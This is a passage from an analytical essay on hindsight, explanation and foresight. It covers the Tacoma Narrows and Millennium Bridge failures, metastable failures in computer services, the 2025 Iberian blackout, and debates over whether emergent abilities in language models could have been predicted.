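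Hindsight bias can also accompany real learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people estimated a quantity for a set of objects and then learned the true values for other objects of the same kind. Afterwards, they remembered their first estimates as more accurate than they had been, but they also made better estimates for new objects. So a person who wrongly says "I knew it all along" may still have learned something that helps with new cases.

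Scientists often preregister their studies, which means publishing their hypotheses and methods before they collect the data. In 2026, Hartmut Blank and colleagues published the first test of whether this protects scientists against hindsight bias. The test, which Rubin quotes, found no evidence that it does. Blank and colleagues suspect that psychologists have overestimated how general the bias is. Preregistration is still useful because other people can read a prediction and see whether it came true, whatever the scientist now remembers having expected.

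### Trout and de Regt on the feeling of understanding

The philosopher J. D. Trout argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that hindsight bias may affect how good an explanation seems, not only how likely an event seems. People often accept an explanation because it makes them feel that they understand. Trout considers this feeling neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and thinks it comes partly from hindsight bias and overconfidence. Once people know how something turned out, a story that leads to that outcome seems obvious, and they are too sure of their own judgement to look for another.

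*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists, like other people, overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is. It draws on experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues, in which people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, wrote out step by step how the devices work, and then rated themselves again. The second ratings were lower. Trying to write out the steps showed people that they did not know them, even though nobody had asked them to predict anything.

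De Regt replied to Trout in 2004. He agrees that the feeling of understanding is an unreliable sign, but he still thinks understanding matters. By understanding he means the skill of using a theory rather than the feeling, and scientists can't explain anything without that skill. The ideal gas theory, for example, doesn't specify which features of a real gas a physicist can safely ignore. She has to judge that for herself, and she will judge badly if she has no grasp of the theory.

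*An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places Trout's and de Regt's views at opposite ends of one spectrum, since both tie understanding to what people can do, such as answer questions and make predictions. Trout treats understanding as an objective property of the person who has it, while de Regt holds that it varies with the context.

De Regt's reply succeeds against anyone who would remove understanding from science altogether, but it does less to answer the worry about explanations made after the fact. A chemist of the 1770s could be very skilled at using the phlogiston theory and see its consequences at once, but he still had to weigh things to find out whether the theory was true.

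### Yudkowsky's complaint about "emergence"

The word "emergence" can give people a feeling of understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, complained about this in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*. He writes that people say intelligence is an emergent phenomenon as if that explained it, but someone who has learned this can "make no new predictions" about how minds behave. He suggests deleting the word from a sentence to see whether anything changes. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", which seems to tell us just as much.

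Yudkowsky objects to using "emergence" as an explanation on its own, but not to saying that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows. For example, chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms, and physicists have a detailed, testable theory of those interactions. He adds that, taken literally, the usual definition covers everything larger than a single quark, so calling something emergent doesn't distinguish it from anything else.

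*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* disputes this last point. It argues that if consciousness is an emergent property of the brain, then no single neuron is conscious to any degree, which could turn out to be false. The essay compares "emergent" to "recursive", which describes a procedure that applies itself to smaller versions of the same problem. Knowing that a sorting method is recursive isn't enough to write the program, but it narrows the search. One reader objected that the definition also covers dull cases, such as a brain weighing more than a kilogram when no single neuron does. Another reader recalled Yudkowsky's complaint that everyone who defends the word gives it a different meaning.

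Other readers replied that the word "emergent" marks a class of explanations and isn't meant to be one itself. In that class, order arises from many local interactions, rather than from a single part or something that directs the whole. A traffic jam, for instance, may be caused by a crash that blocks two lanes, or it may form without a crash because each driver in dense traffic brakes a little harder than the car in front. Someone who learns that a jam was emergent in this sense knows not to look for a crash and may suggest a lower speed limit.

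This is a fair defence of the word, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's main point. Predicting how dense traffic must be before a jam forms requires a model of how quickly drivers react and how hard they brake. Similarly, calling a language model's ability to add "emergent" rules out the idea that one parameter does the adding, but it does not predict which sums the model will get wrong. Someone who traces the ability to a mechanism for carrying digits can predict those errors, so Yudkowsky accepts that kind of claim.

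## What engineering failures taught and whether the lessons carried over

Engineers often have to act on explanations made after the fact. When a bridge falls or a power grid fails, investigators work out why, and other people use their answer to build or repair something. If the next system works, that is a weaker test of the explanation's predictive power than it seems, because a repair can work even when the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

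### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, opened in July 1940 with a main span of 853 metres. Its deck was only 12 metres wide and 2.4 metres deep, and it rippled up and down in ordinary winds. On the morning of 7 November, in a wind of about 68 kilometres an hour, the deck began to twist. According to UNLV's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, one side rose as much as 9 metres above the other. The first chunk of concrete fell at 11:00, and the centre span fell soon after.

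Physics textbooks long taught the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as a case of resonance. Small pushes on a child's swing build up a large motion when they keep time with the swing. Wind can also push in a regular rhythm, because it sheds eddies alternately from the top and bottom of a blunt object. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse*, in Physics Today, quotes one textbook's conclusion that the wind's force was "in resonance with a natural frequency of the structure".

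The engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan rejected the resonance explanation in 1991. At that morning's wind speed, eddies should have left a deck of that depth nearly once a second, but the deck twisted about once every five seconds, so the two rhythms did not match. Resonance should also cause the largest motion at the one wind speed where the rhythms match, and less motion in faster winds. The twisting had no such peak, as the physicist Bernard Feldman also concluded in 2003.

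Billah and Scanlan's alternative was flutter, in which the deck's own movement creates the force that drives it. Roughly, it works like this:

1. Something starts a small twist, and the windward edge of the deck rises.
2. The wind breaks away from the tilted edge and forms an eddy on top of it. Pressure inside the eddy is low, so it pulls the edge further up.
3. The stiffness of the bridge stops the twist and turns it back. By then the eddy has drifted to the downwind half of the deck, and it pulls that side up just as that side is rising anyway.
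4. The same thing happens underneath when the deck tilts the other way, so every twist takes a little more energy from the wind.

In a slow wind, the eddy is still over the windward half when that half starts to fall, so the eddy pulls against the motion and the twist dies out.

Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reduce this to one equation:

y″ + (b − a)y′ + ω²y = 0

Here y is how far the deck has moved from its resting position, y′ its speed, y″ its acceleration and ω its natural frequency. Friction in the structure, b, resists the motion. The wind pushes along with the motion with strength a, which depends on the wind speed. If b is larger than a, any movement shrinks. If a is larger, the peaks grow like e^(kt), with k = (a − b)/2. If a exceeds b by only 0.02 per second, each five-second twist is about 5 per cent larger than the last, and the motion doubles about every 70 seconds. The wind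 does not need to gust in rhythm for this to happen. Other effects slow the growth once the motion is large, which is why the bridge could twist for a while before it broke.

Designers had some warning. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including the one at Wheeling on the Ohio River in 1854, but by the 1930s bridge engineers treated wind mainly as a steady sideways push. Aircraft engineers had a mathematical theory of flutter in wings by 1935. A blunt deck disturbs the air differently from a wing, so bridge engineers could not have applied the theory directly to the Tacoma bridge and would have had to measure the forces on a model. Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington was testing models of the bridge because it rippled, and he proposed changes to the deck a few days before it fell. The designers did not expect the collapse, but people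 in 1940 could have found out that it might happen.

The lesson carried over well, long before engineers had settled the explanation. The replacement Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1950 with a deck stiffened by trusses about 10 metres deep, after wind tunnel tests, and designers of long bridges have tested models in wind tunnels ever since. These tests reveal flutter even if the engineer running them believes the cause is resonance. But an engineer who relied only on the textbook explanation of resonance could have made a serious mistake. Resonance would leave a deck safe in winds well above the speed that triggers it, whereas with flutter the deck is safe only if the twisting starts at a wind speed higher than any the site will ever get.

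### The Millennium Bridge and the bridges that swayed before it

Sixty years later, London's Millennium Bridge had much the same problem, caused by pedestrians instead of wind. The shallow suspension footbridge over the Thames opened on 10 June 2000. Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues* estimates that at least 100,000 people came on the first day, with at most 2,000 on the bridge at once. The deck swayed sideways so much that people had trouble keeping their balance, and the bridge closed two days later.

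Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000), published that month, called the effect "previously unrecognised". In fact crowds had been making bridges sway for decades. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, collected almost 30 cases, including these:

| Year reported | Bridge | What happened |
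|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Erlach footbridge, Germany | Strong swaying with 300 to 400 people crossing |
| 1975 | Auckland Harbour Bridge, New Zealand | Swayed during a public demonstration |
| 1977 | Groves Bridge, Chester, UK | Swayed when full of spectators at a rowing regatta |
| 1990 | Footbridge at the exhibition centre in Birmingham, UK | Swayed after major events |
| 1993 | Toda Park Bridge, Japan | Swayed more than a centimetre with up to 2,000 people on it |
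| 1999 | Solférino footbridge, Paris | Swaying grew exponentially once it passed a certain size |

The Cambridge engineer David Newland judged that the effect was documented but not well known. His *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge* (2003) describes the 1993 paper on a bridge of similar size. Designers also had a reason not to look for the effect. A walker's sideways push is about a tenth as strong as the downward push and alternates between left and right, so designers assumed that the sideways pushes of a crowd would cancel out.

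### How many walkers it takes

Over the following months, Arup, the firm that had engineered the bridge, had groups of people walk across it while instruments recorded the motion. The main finding, reported in *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001), was that the average walker pushes the deck in the direction it is already moving, with a force proportional to its speed. Walkers therefore act as "negative dampers", as Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* describes it, and affect the bridge in the same way as the wind in the flutter equation.

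Arup's engineers derived a formula for the critical number of walkers from this. If the deck moves at speed v, a walker in the middle of the span pushes with a force of about kv, and Arup measured k at around 300 newtons for each metre per second. Walkers near the ends have less effect because the deck moves less there, and over the whole span this halves the average. The span's own damping resists with a force of 4πfζM times its speed, where f is its natural frequency, M the mass that takes part in the sway, and ζ the damping as a fraction of critical damping, the amount at which a displaced bridge would return to rest without swinging at all. The two are equal when

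N = 8πfζM / k

With fewer than N walkers, the sway dies away. With more, it grows.

One set of published values for the north span has f at 1.035 swings a second, M at 113,000 kilograms and ζ at about 1 per cent, which gives N ≈ 98. In a crowd test on that span, strong swaying began at about 160 walkers. The formula is only a rough guide, but it gets the order of magnitude right and errs on the safe side. It also explains why the swaying seemed to switch on and off, since adding or removing a few people could move the crowd across the threshold.

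The obvious remedies were to limit the crowd, stiffen the bridge or add damping. Arup chose damping and aimed for 15 to 20 per cent of critical damping, according to *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*. At that level, the formula gives a threshold of roughly 1,500 to 2,000 walkers for the north span. That span is 81 metres long and 4 metres wide, and would hold about 500 people at the opening-day density. Engineers installed 37 viscous dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers, and more than 50 weights on springs that absorb vibration. The bridge reopened in February 2002, and crowds have not made it sway like that again.

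### Whether the walkers fell into step

The repair settled whether the bridge would sway but not why walkers push with the motion. Arup's first explanation was that people had been walking in step. The mathematician Steven Strogatz and four colleagues turned this into a theory in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (2005). In their model, each walker's position in the stride, θ, changes at the rate

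θ′ = ω + cA sin(ψ − θ + α)

where ω is the walker's natural pace, A the size of the sway, ψ the bridge's position in its own cycle, c how strongly people react to the sway, and α a constant delay. If the bridge is still, A is zero and everyone walks at their own pace, so their pushes largely cancel. When the crowd is large enough, a chance sway pulls some of them towards the bridge's rhythm. They then push together, which makes the sway larger and pulls in more walkers. Swaying and walking in step should begin at the same crowd size.

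The model reproduced the threshold in Arup's tests. But another model, in *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges (2005)*, also closely matched the tests, and so did Arup's own formula, which doesn't include footsteps. Predicting the critical number correctly therefore could not show that the walkers had fallen into step.

Belykh and colleagues argue that walkers did not need to fall into step to make the bridge sway. One of the team, Allan McRobie, had also worked on the 2005 theory with Strogatz. Their explanation starts with two people who are out of step, one standing on the left foot and the other on the right. On a still deck, their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck moves left during the step, one person's leg leans further from the vertical and pushes harder, while the other's becomes more upright and pushes less. The net push is then to the left, in the direction the deck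 is moving. Other timings can have the opposite effect, but on average, over a wide range of walking speeds, walkers add to the motion.

They tested this in three simulations, adding walkers one at a time as Arup had. In the simplest, every walker's timing is fixed, so nobody can fall into step, but the bridge still becomes unstable. In the one most prone to synchrony, the walkers fall into step only after the swaying starts. An earlier analysis of that model had supported synchrony as the cause, but it used crowds of fixed size and let each run settle, which hides the order of events.

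The observations mostly support Belykh and colleagues' theory. Video of the opening day shows people's heads and shoulders moving together, as they would on any swaying deck, but Belykh and colleagues know of no footage that shows feet landing together. At Toda Park, researchers estimated from video that at most 20 per cent of walkers were in step. When a crowd crossed Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge in 2003, the bridge swayed at two frequencies at once, and neither matched the average walking pace. The Millennium Bridge's central span swayed at 0.49 swings a second, about half the rate at which people normally rock from side to side. All these facts were available by 2003, but they are still a fair test in Worrall's sense because nobody had to adjust the newer theory to fit them.

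However, the newer account depends on how walkers place their feet to keep their balance, which is still uncertain. In the simplest simulation, walkers reduce the sway if they respond to their speed relative to the deck and increase it if they respond to their speed relative to the ground outside. Belykh and colleagues cite treadmill experiments with virtual reality as some evidence that people respond to their speed relative to the ground, but admit that there is little evidence either way.

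The repair worked while this argument was still going on because Arup had measured how much damping each walker takes away and could calculate how much to add. By Woodward's standard, this relationship between walkers and damping is a real but shallow explanation, like the equation for the height of a plant. Engineers can use it to predict what would happen with more walkers or more damping, but not what would happen if people walked differently.

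The deeper question matters for the next bridge because a designer who believes in synchrony might leave expensive dampers off a bridge that sways at 0.4 swings a second, reasoning that nobody would walk slowly enough to match it. Belykh and colleagues consider that dangerous. Arup's tests had already found no frequency low enough to be safe.

Some designers have learned the lesson better than others. For a 140-metre footbridge at Singapore's airport, engineers calculated that a crowd would make it sway too much and then checked this with up to 150 volunteers. But Squibb Park Bridge in Brooklyn, which opened in 2013 and was meant to bounce gently, also began to sway sideways. Its owners closed it, spent $2.5 million on repairs, reopened it in 2017 and demolished it two years later amid doubts about the structure itself.

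### Computer services that stay broken

Some computer services stay overloaded after the original fault has gone, unlike a bridge that stops swaying when the crowd leaves. Nathan Bronson and colleagues called this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems (2021)*, drawing on a decade of outages in very large systems. They note that it can happen without broken hardware, a software bug or a wrong setting, and that the root cause is often a feature meant to make the system faster or more reliable.

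Retries are such a feature. If a program gets no reply to a request, it sends the request again, which is sensible when a message has been lost. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and its users send 800. Each user's program waits one second for a reply and retries once if none comes. The service answers almost every request immediately, so there are hardly any retries.

Now a fault stops the service for ten seconds. Users send 8,000 requests during that time, and their programs add about 7,200 retries, so some 15,200 requests are waiting when the service comes back. It handles them in order at 1,000 a second, so a new request has to wait about 15 seconds, but the program that sent it times out after one second and sends another. Each user request now produces two, and 1,600 arrive every second. Although the fault is over and the number of users has not changed, the queue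 grows by 600 a second and holds more than 50,000 requests a minute later. The service is running at full capacity on requests that have already timed out, so nobody gets a useful reply.

At 400 user requests a second, the service recovers from the same fault in under a minute. About 7,600 requests pile up, but even with retries only 800 a second arrive, so the queue shrinks. The service in this example is therefore safe below 500 user requests a second and overloaded above 1,000. Between those figures it looks healthy until something interrupts it. Engineers then have to discard the queue or turn away users until demand is below 500. Allowing only one retry for every ten requests would have prevented the problem, because at 800 user requests a second no more than 880 would arrive and the queue would shrink.

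Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched companies' published outage reports for metastable failures. They found 22 cases at 11 organisations, and retries kept the failure going in more than half of them. They also attributed at least 4 of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages over the previous decade to metastable failure. The 22 cases don't show how common such failures are, because the researchers searched specifically for them, and 15 outages at one company are a small sample. But the researchers also built small services and deliberately made them fail in the same ways, which is better evidence for the mechanism than reports written afterwards.

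Engineers could have foreseen much of this. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon, praised the 2021 paper but thought it overstated how new the problem was, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research knew it well (Brooker 2021). In 1984 John Nagle described a similar problem on the Internet, where computers that resent delayed messages could congest a network and keep it congested. This happened in October 1986, when the data rate between two sites in Berkeley a few hundred metres apart fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Programmers then changed the rules for sending so that computers slow down when messages go missing. People who later designed retries for web services faced the same problem at the application level, and many did not apply the earlier remedy.

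Bronson and colleagues described the existing defences against metastable failures as ad hoc, developed after each failure, and left open how to build a system that resists kinds nobody has seen yet. Later work has used the explanation of these failures to make predictions. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses queueing theory and simulation to predict when a service is vulnerable, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) offers a simple model for predicting whether a given system has metastable failure states.

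Engineers do not yet routinely apply the lessons of earlier failures. According to Amazon's account of a large outage in October 2025, engineers repaired the initial fault in less than three hours. By then, a system that manages the company's physical servers had such a large backlog that each task expired before the system could finish it and went back into the queue. Engineers took about three more hours to get that system working again.

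### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. A 49-member panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. The panel called the blackout the first of its kind because excessive voltage caused it.

Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating current without doing any work. Too much of it raises the voltage. Long power lines produce reactive power, and the less electricity they carry, the more the voltage rises. Generators can absorb some of it, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators switch on for this purpose.

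ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power on the Iberian grid swings back and forth 0.63 times a second, because of power electronics in southern Spain |
| 12:19–12:22 | Distant parts of the European grid swing against each other, once every five seconds |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, smaller ones drop another 208, and voltage climbs |
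| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France goes, and the grid collapses |

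Operators had stopped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. Both steps left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Most renewable plants then made the problem worse, because Spain required them to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 when it cut its output to 50, just when the grid needed it to absorb more. Several large conventional generators also absorbed less than they should have. About 42 per cent of the shunt reactors' capacity was switched off, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors during the swings, and the operators had no time to reconnect reactors by hand.

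Generators disconnect themselves when the voltage is too high, to protect their equipment. Each one that did so stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest. Some disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. But even those that complied had little margin. Spain at times let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with a limit of 420 elsewhere in Europe, and it required some generators to stay connected only up to 435.

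### How good the explanation of the blackout is

Explanations of the blackout appeared long before the panel's. Two days after the event, Carbon Brief's *What we do* (2025) noted that many media outlets had already blamed renewable energy, with very little data. In June 2025 the Spanish grid operator blamed generators that had disconnected when they should not have (Red Eléctrica 2025). The panel agreed that some had done so, but it also faulted voltage rules and manual switching, which were not the generators' responsibility. The panel included a Red Eléctrica expert, but its two leaders came from grid operators in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect.

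The panel's account is more than a plausible story because the panel also simulated what would have happened under different conditions. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade. Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step even with more inertia from the spinning mass of conventional generators, which many commentators said was missing. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also denies that too much renewable energy or too little inertia was the cause. Bialek (2026) attributes the blackout to several technical weaknesses in a grid whose operators had not adapted its control enough to a fast-changing mix of generators.

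The general loop is well supported, but the evidence has gaps. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that owners of some generators had no fault records, so the panel could not find out why those units disconnected. The clocks on different instruments also disagreed by enough to leave the exact order of some events uncertain, which matters because each failure in a cascade helps cause the next.

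People already knew about many of the individual risks. The voltage limits and the rule for renewable plants were written down. EPRI, an electricity research institute, notes that changes in power trading on the hour had contributed to swings before, and that some large generators lacked the devices that damp them. The panel also found the root causes strikingly similar to those of a 2024 failure in south-east Europe, and amended two recommendations from that inquiry. Nobody seems to have worked out how fast these weaknesses would combine. The standard security calculations had shown no problems that morning, according to Digital Substation, but such calculations typically test whether the grid can survive the loss of any one component.

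Europe's rules for classifying incidents and the grid's automatic defences were designed for other kinds of failure than the one that blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (gruizlegal, 2026) reprints a passage of the report in which the panel notes that Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds. Under the European rules, high voltage counts as a violation only after 30 seconds, so this did not qualify. The automatic defences worked as designed, but they cut off customers when there is too little generation, which does nothing to lower a voltage that is too high.

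It is too early to know whether the lessons will help. The panel recommends automatic switching of reactors, renewable plants that respond to voltage, and the 420-kilovolt limit for Spain, but grid operators do not have to follow its advice. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes a later failure, in which a broken wire led to overloaded lines and cut off an area that had too little generation of its own and lost power. This is little evidence about the lessons, because the failure was a power shortage, which is a familiar problem, and it happened before the Iberian panel had reported.

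### Whether foresight comes from building several

These cases are relevant to Duane Hybertson's claim that engineers gain foresight about a type of system by building several of them. Simulating and revising a single design helps, but in his view it yields "only limited hindsight". According to Adcock and colleagues, he also holds that real foresight requires engineers to observe the systems methodically, relate what emerges to differences in design, and share the results.

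Before the Millennium Bridge swayed in 2000, people had already watched plenty of other bridges sway under crowds. But the reports were scattered across decades and countries, and few designers had read them. This experience did not help designers predict the problem until someone collected the reports.

It is also hard to know in advance which systems are of the same type. The bridges in the table above include a girder bridge, a cable-stayed bridge and an arch, and a designer who looked only at shallow suspension footbridges would have missed all three. The bridges belong together because they had low sideways frequencies and little damping, and engineers learned that these properties were what mattered when they explained the swaying. Similarly, Spain's operators had decades of experience with their grid, but much of it came from a time when large spinning generators provided most of the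 voltage control, and the grid had gradually become a different type of system.

Hybertson's claim that foresight is "virtually impossible" for a new type seems too strong. Nagle described how congestion could cripple the Internet two years before it did, based on how its computers resend messages and on trouble he had seen on a smaller network. Aircraft engineers had the theory that bridge designers lacked in 1940. In both cases the system was new in some respects, but someone already understood the interaction that would cause the trouble. Building and watching several systems is probably the surest way to find an interaction that nobody has thought of. Once engineers can explain it, they can look for it in unbuilt designs, which the 2025 models of metastable failure are meant to help them do.

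## Whether jumps in language model ability could have been forecast

Developers of language models repeatedly build the same type of system at different sizes, so they should be able to foresee a lot about new models if Hybertson is right about how engineers gain foresight. They can often estimate a larger model's loss well by fitting a scaling law to small models. But in 2022 researchers drew attention to abilities that larger models had and small models seemed to lack altogether.

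Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models alone. Scores stay near random guessing as models grow, then rise steeply past a certain size.

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and models in Google's LaMDA family until they reached 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports scores of 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. These figures include no model between 13 and 175 billion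 parameters, so they can't show how sudden the rise was.

Abilities also depend on factors other than model size. Wei and colleagues counted 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better than chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models, each more than twice its size, did not. They suggest that better training data or differences in design may explain this.

Researchers have also misjudged why a model lacked an ability. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers thought the cause might be its design or its training to predict the next piece of text, and they suggested building a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. But Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model later scored above chance without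 that change. The developers' explanation fitted everything known about GPT-3, but relying on it would have led to the wrong prediction about PaLM.

### Ten correct tokens in a row

In 2023 a team at Stanford argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the fact that a language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the test gives one point if all ten are right and nothing otherwise. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the point is p¹⁰:

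| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the score for whole answers stays low at first and then rises sharply. The formula is only an approximation because, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, errors within one answer are not independent.

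Small tests exaggerate jumps in ability. A model that gets half its tokens right would get all ten tokens of a ten-token answer right about once in a thousand tries. On a test of 100 such questions, it would have a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero and appearing to have no ability.

A multiple-choice test can produce a jump in scores even when the answer is a single token. Suppose the first of four options is correct and a model gives the options probabilities of 0.24, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25. It picks the second option and scores zero. A slightly better model that gives the first option 0.28 and the others 0.24 each gets full marks, although its probabilities are almost the same.

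Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. Asking many more questions showed that even the smallest model got more whole answers right than it would have by chance. Scores also fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula implies.

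"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported jumps. More than 92 per cent of the jumps in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. The paper also describes deliberately producing jumps in networks that classify images of handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with network size, but the score jumped when networks got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

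Some of the jumps may also be luck. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 families of models, which makes almost 90,000 combinations. Searching that many could turn up some jumps by chance, which is the objection Mayo raises to the study of infant care.

Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring might hide gradual progress. They found that the loss on six tasks was already improving in small models whose scores had not yet risen. But they considered this explanation incomplete because it could not be used to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

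### Whether the scoring argument predicts anything

The scoring argument does well by Woodward's standard. It implies what would have happened with longer answers, more questions or a different scoring rule, and the test results matched. It is less clear that anyone could have used it to forecast the jump in arithmetic. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that researchers developed the smooth measures only after they had seen the jumps.

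To forecast a jump in ability, developers would first have had to measure the right quantity in small models, such as the loss per token. Suppose a developer has two models, one ten times the size of the other, which get 70 and 80 per cent of tokens right. Their losses on these tokens are −ln 0.7 = 0.357 and −ln 0.8 = 0.223, so a tenfold increase in size has multiplied the loss by 0.626. If the trend continues, a third model ten times larger again will have a loss of 0.140 and get 87 per cent of tokens right. Before training any larger models, the developer can therefore predict that the third will get 25 per cent of ten-token answers entirely right, and that a fourth, ten times larger still, will get 42 per cent.

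Such a forecast is sensitive to small errors in token accuracy, though. If the third model gets 90 per cent of tokens right instead of 87, it will get 35 per cent of whole answers right instead of 25. The method also works only for an ability that someone has thought of and can break into small steps. CSET gives the example of a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks. There is no obvious way to score such a plan piece by piece, as one can score a sum by counting correct digits.

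The smooth measure may also matter less than whether the whole answer is right. An accountant would find a model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit sum right about as useless as one that gets five right. So a jump in whole answers can be a real change in what people can do with the model, even if nothing changed suddenly inside it. The House Science Committee in the United States overstated the case when it wrote that the 2023 paper had led to the earlier one being "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages.

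### Thresholds that smooth scoring does not remove

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the scoring argument had fully ruled out emergence. In one reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of tasks, regardless of size or training time.

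On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages. On these, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exam questions with smooth measures to see whether the threshold would disappear. One measure was the probability a model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right values (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. On both measures, models still did better than guessing only when their loss was below the same threshold.

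The Brier score fell before the threshold, but only towards 0.75. A model that picks one of four options at random with complete confidence scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. It can halve that average by assigning equal probability to every option, without learning anything about the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that jumps in the LaMDA family disappear, so some of the smooth progress they saw may have come from reduced overconfidence.

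Scores start to improve once the loss falls below the threshold of 2.2, but they rise gradually. Du and colleagues did not rescore the word problems with smooth measures, so the scoring argument may still apply to those.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes a similar case for very small models. It describes several smooth measures that change abruptly at the same time, including the length of the words a model writes and the vocabulary it uses.

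A threshold in loss would help forecasters because they can estimate loss from a scaling law. Suppose the scaling law has a floor of 1.8 and an exponent α of 0.3, and a model with a billion parameters has a loss of 2.4. Reaching the threshold of 2.2 would mean reducing the distance from the floor from 0.6 to 0.4, which takes a model (0.6/0.4)^(1/0.3), or about 3.9, times as large. But Du and colleagues learned where the threshold was from models that had already crossed it. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their mixture of training text, because losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text.

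### Models that differ only in their seed

Real language models can behave like the ten invented ones, only three of which learned to add. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2026) that, on many tasks, models of the same size that differ only in their random seed either solve the task reliably or fail it entirely. Larger models are more likely to solve it.

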